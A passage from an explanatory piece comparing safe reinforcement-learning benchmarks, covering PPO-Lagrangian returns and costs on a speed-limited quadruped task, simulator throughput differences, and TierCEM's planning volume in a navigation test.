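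Returns from the two benchmarks are not comparable, even for tasks with similar names. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made their navigation tasks harder than those in Safety-Gymnasium, and their budgets and training times differ from those of Wagner and colleagues. However, they closely matched one task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. After 2 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of about 3,000 and a cost of about 25 in both simulators. The Push-T results can't be compared with either benchmark because they measure distance and the share of violating steps.

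How long search takes also depends on the simulator. Safety-Gymnasium ran at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the hardware that Tomilin and colleagues used, while their own simulator ran at 340,000 to about a million. Their full comparison took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium. At such speeds, it is practical to train policies on many more simulated samples, but a physical robot still learns in real time. In the navigation test, TierCEM simulated 12,000 plans for every four actions the robot carried out.
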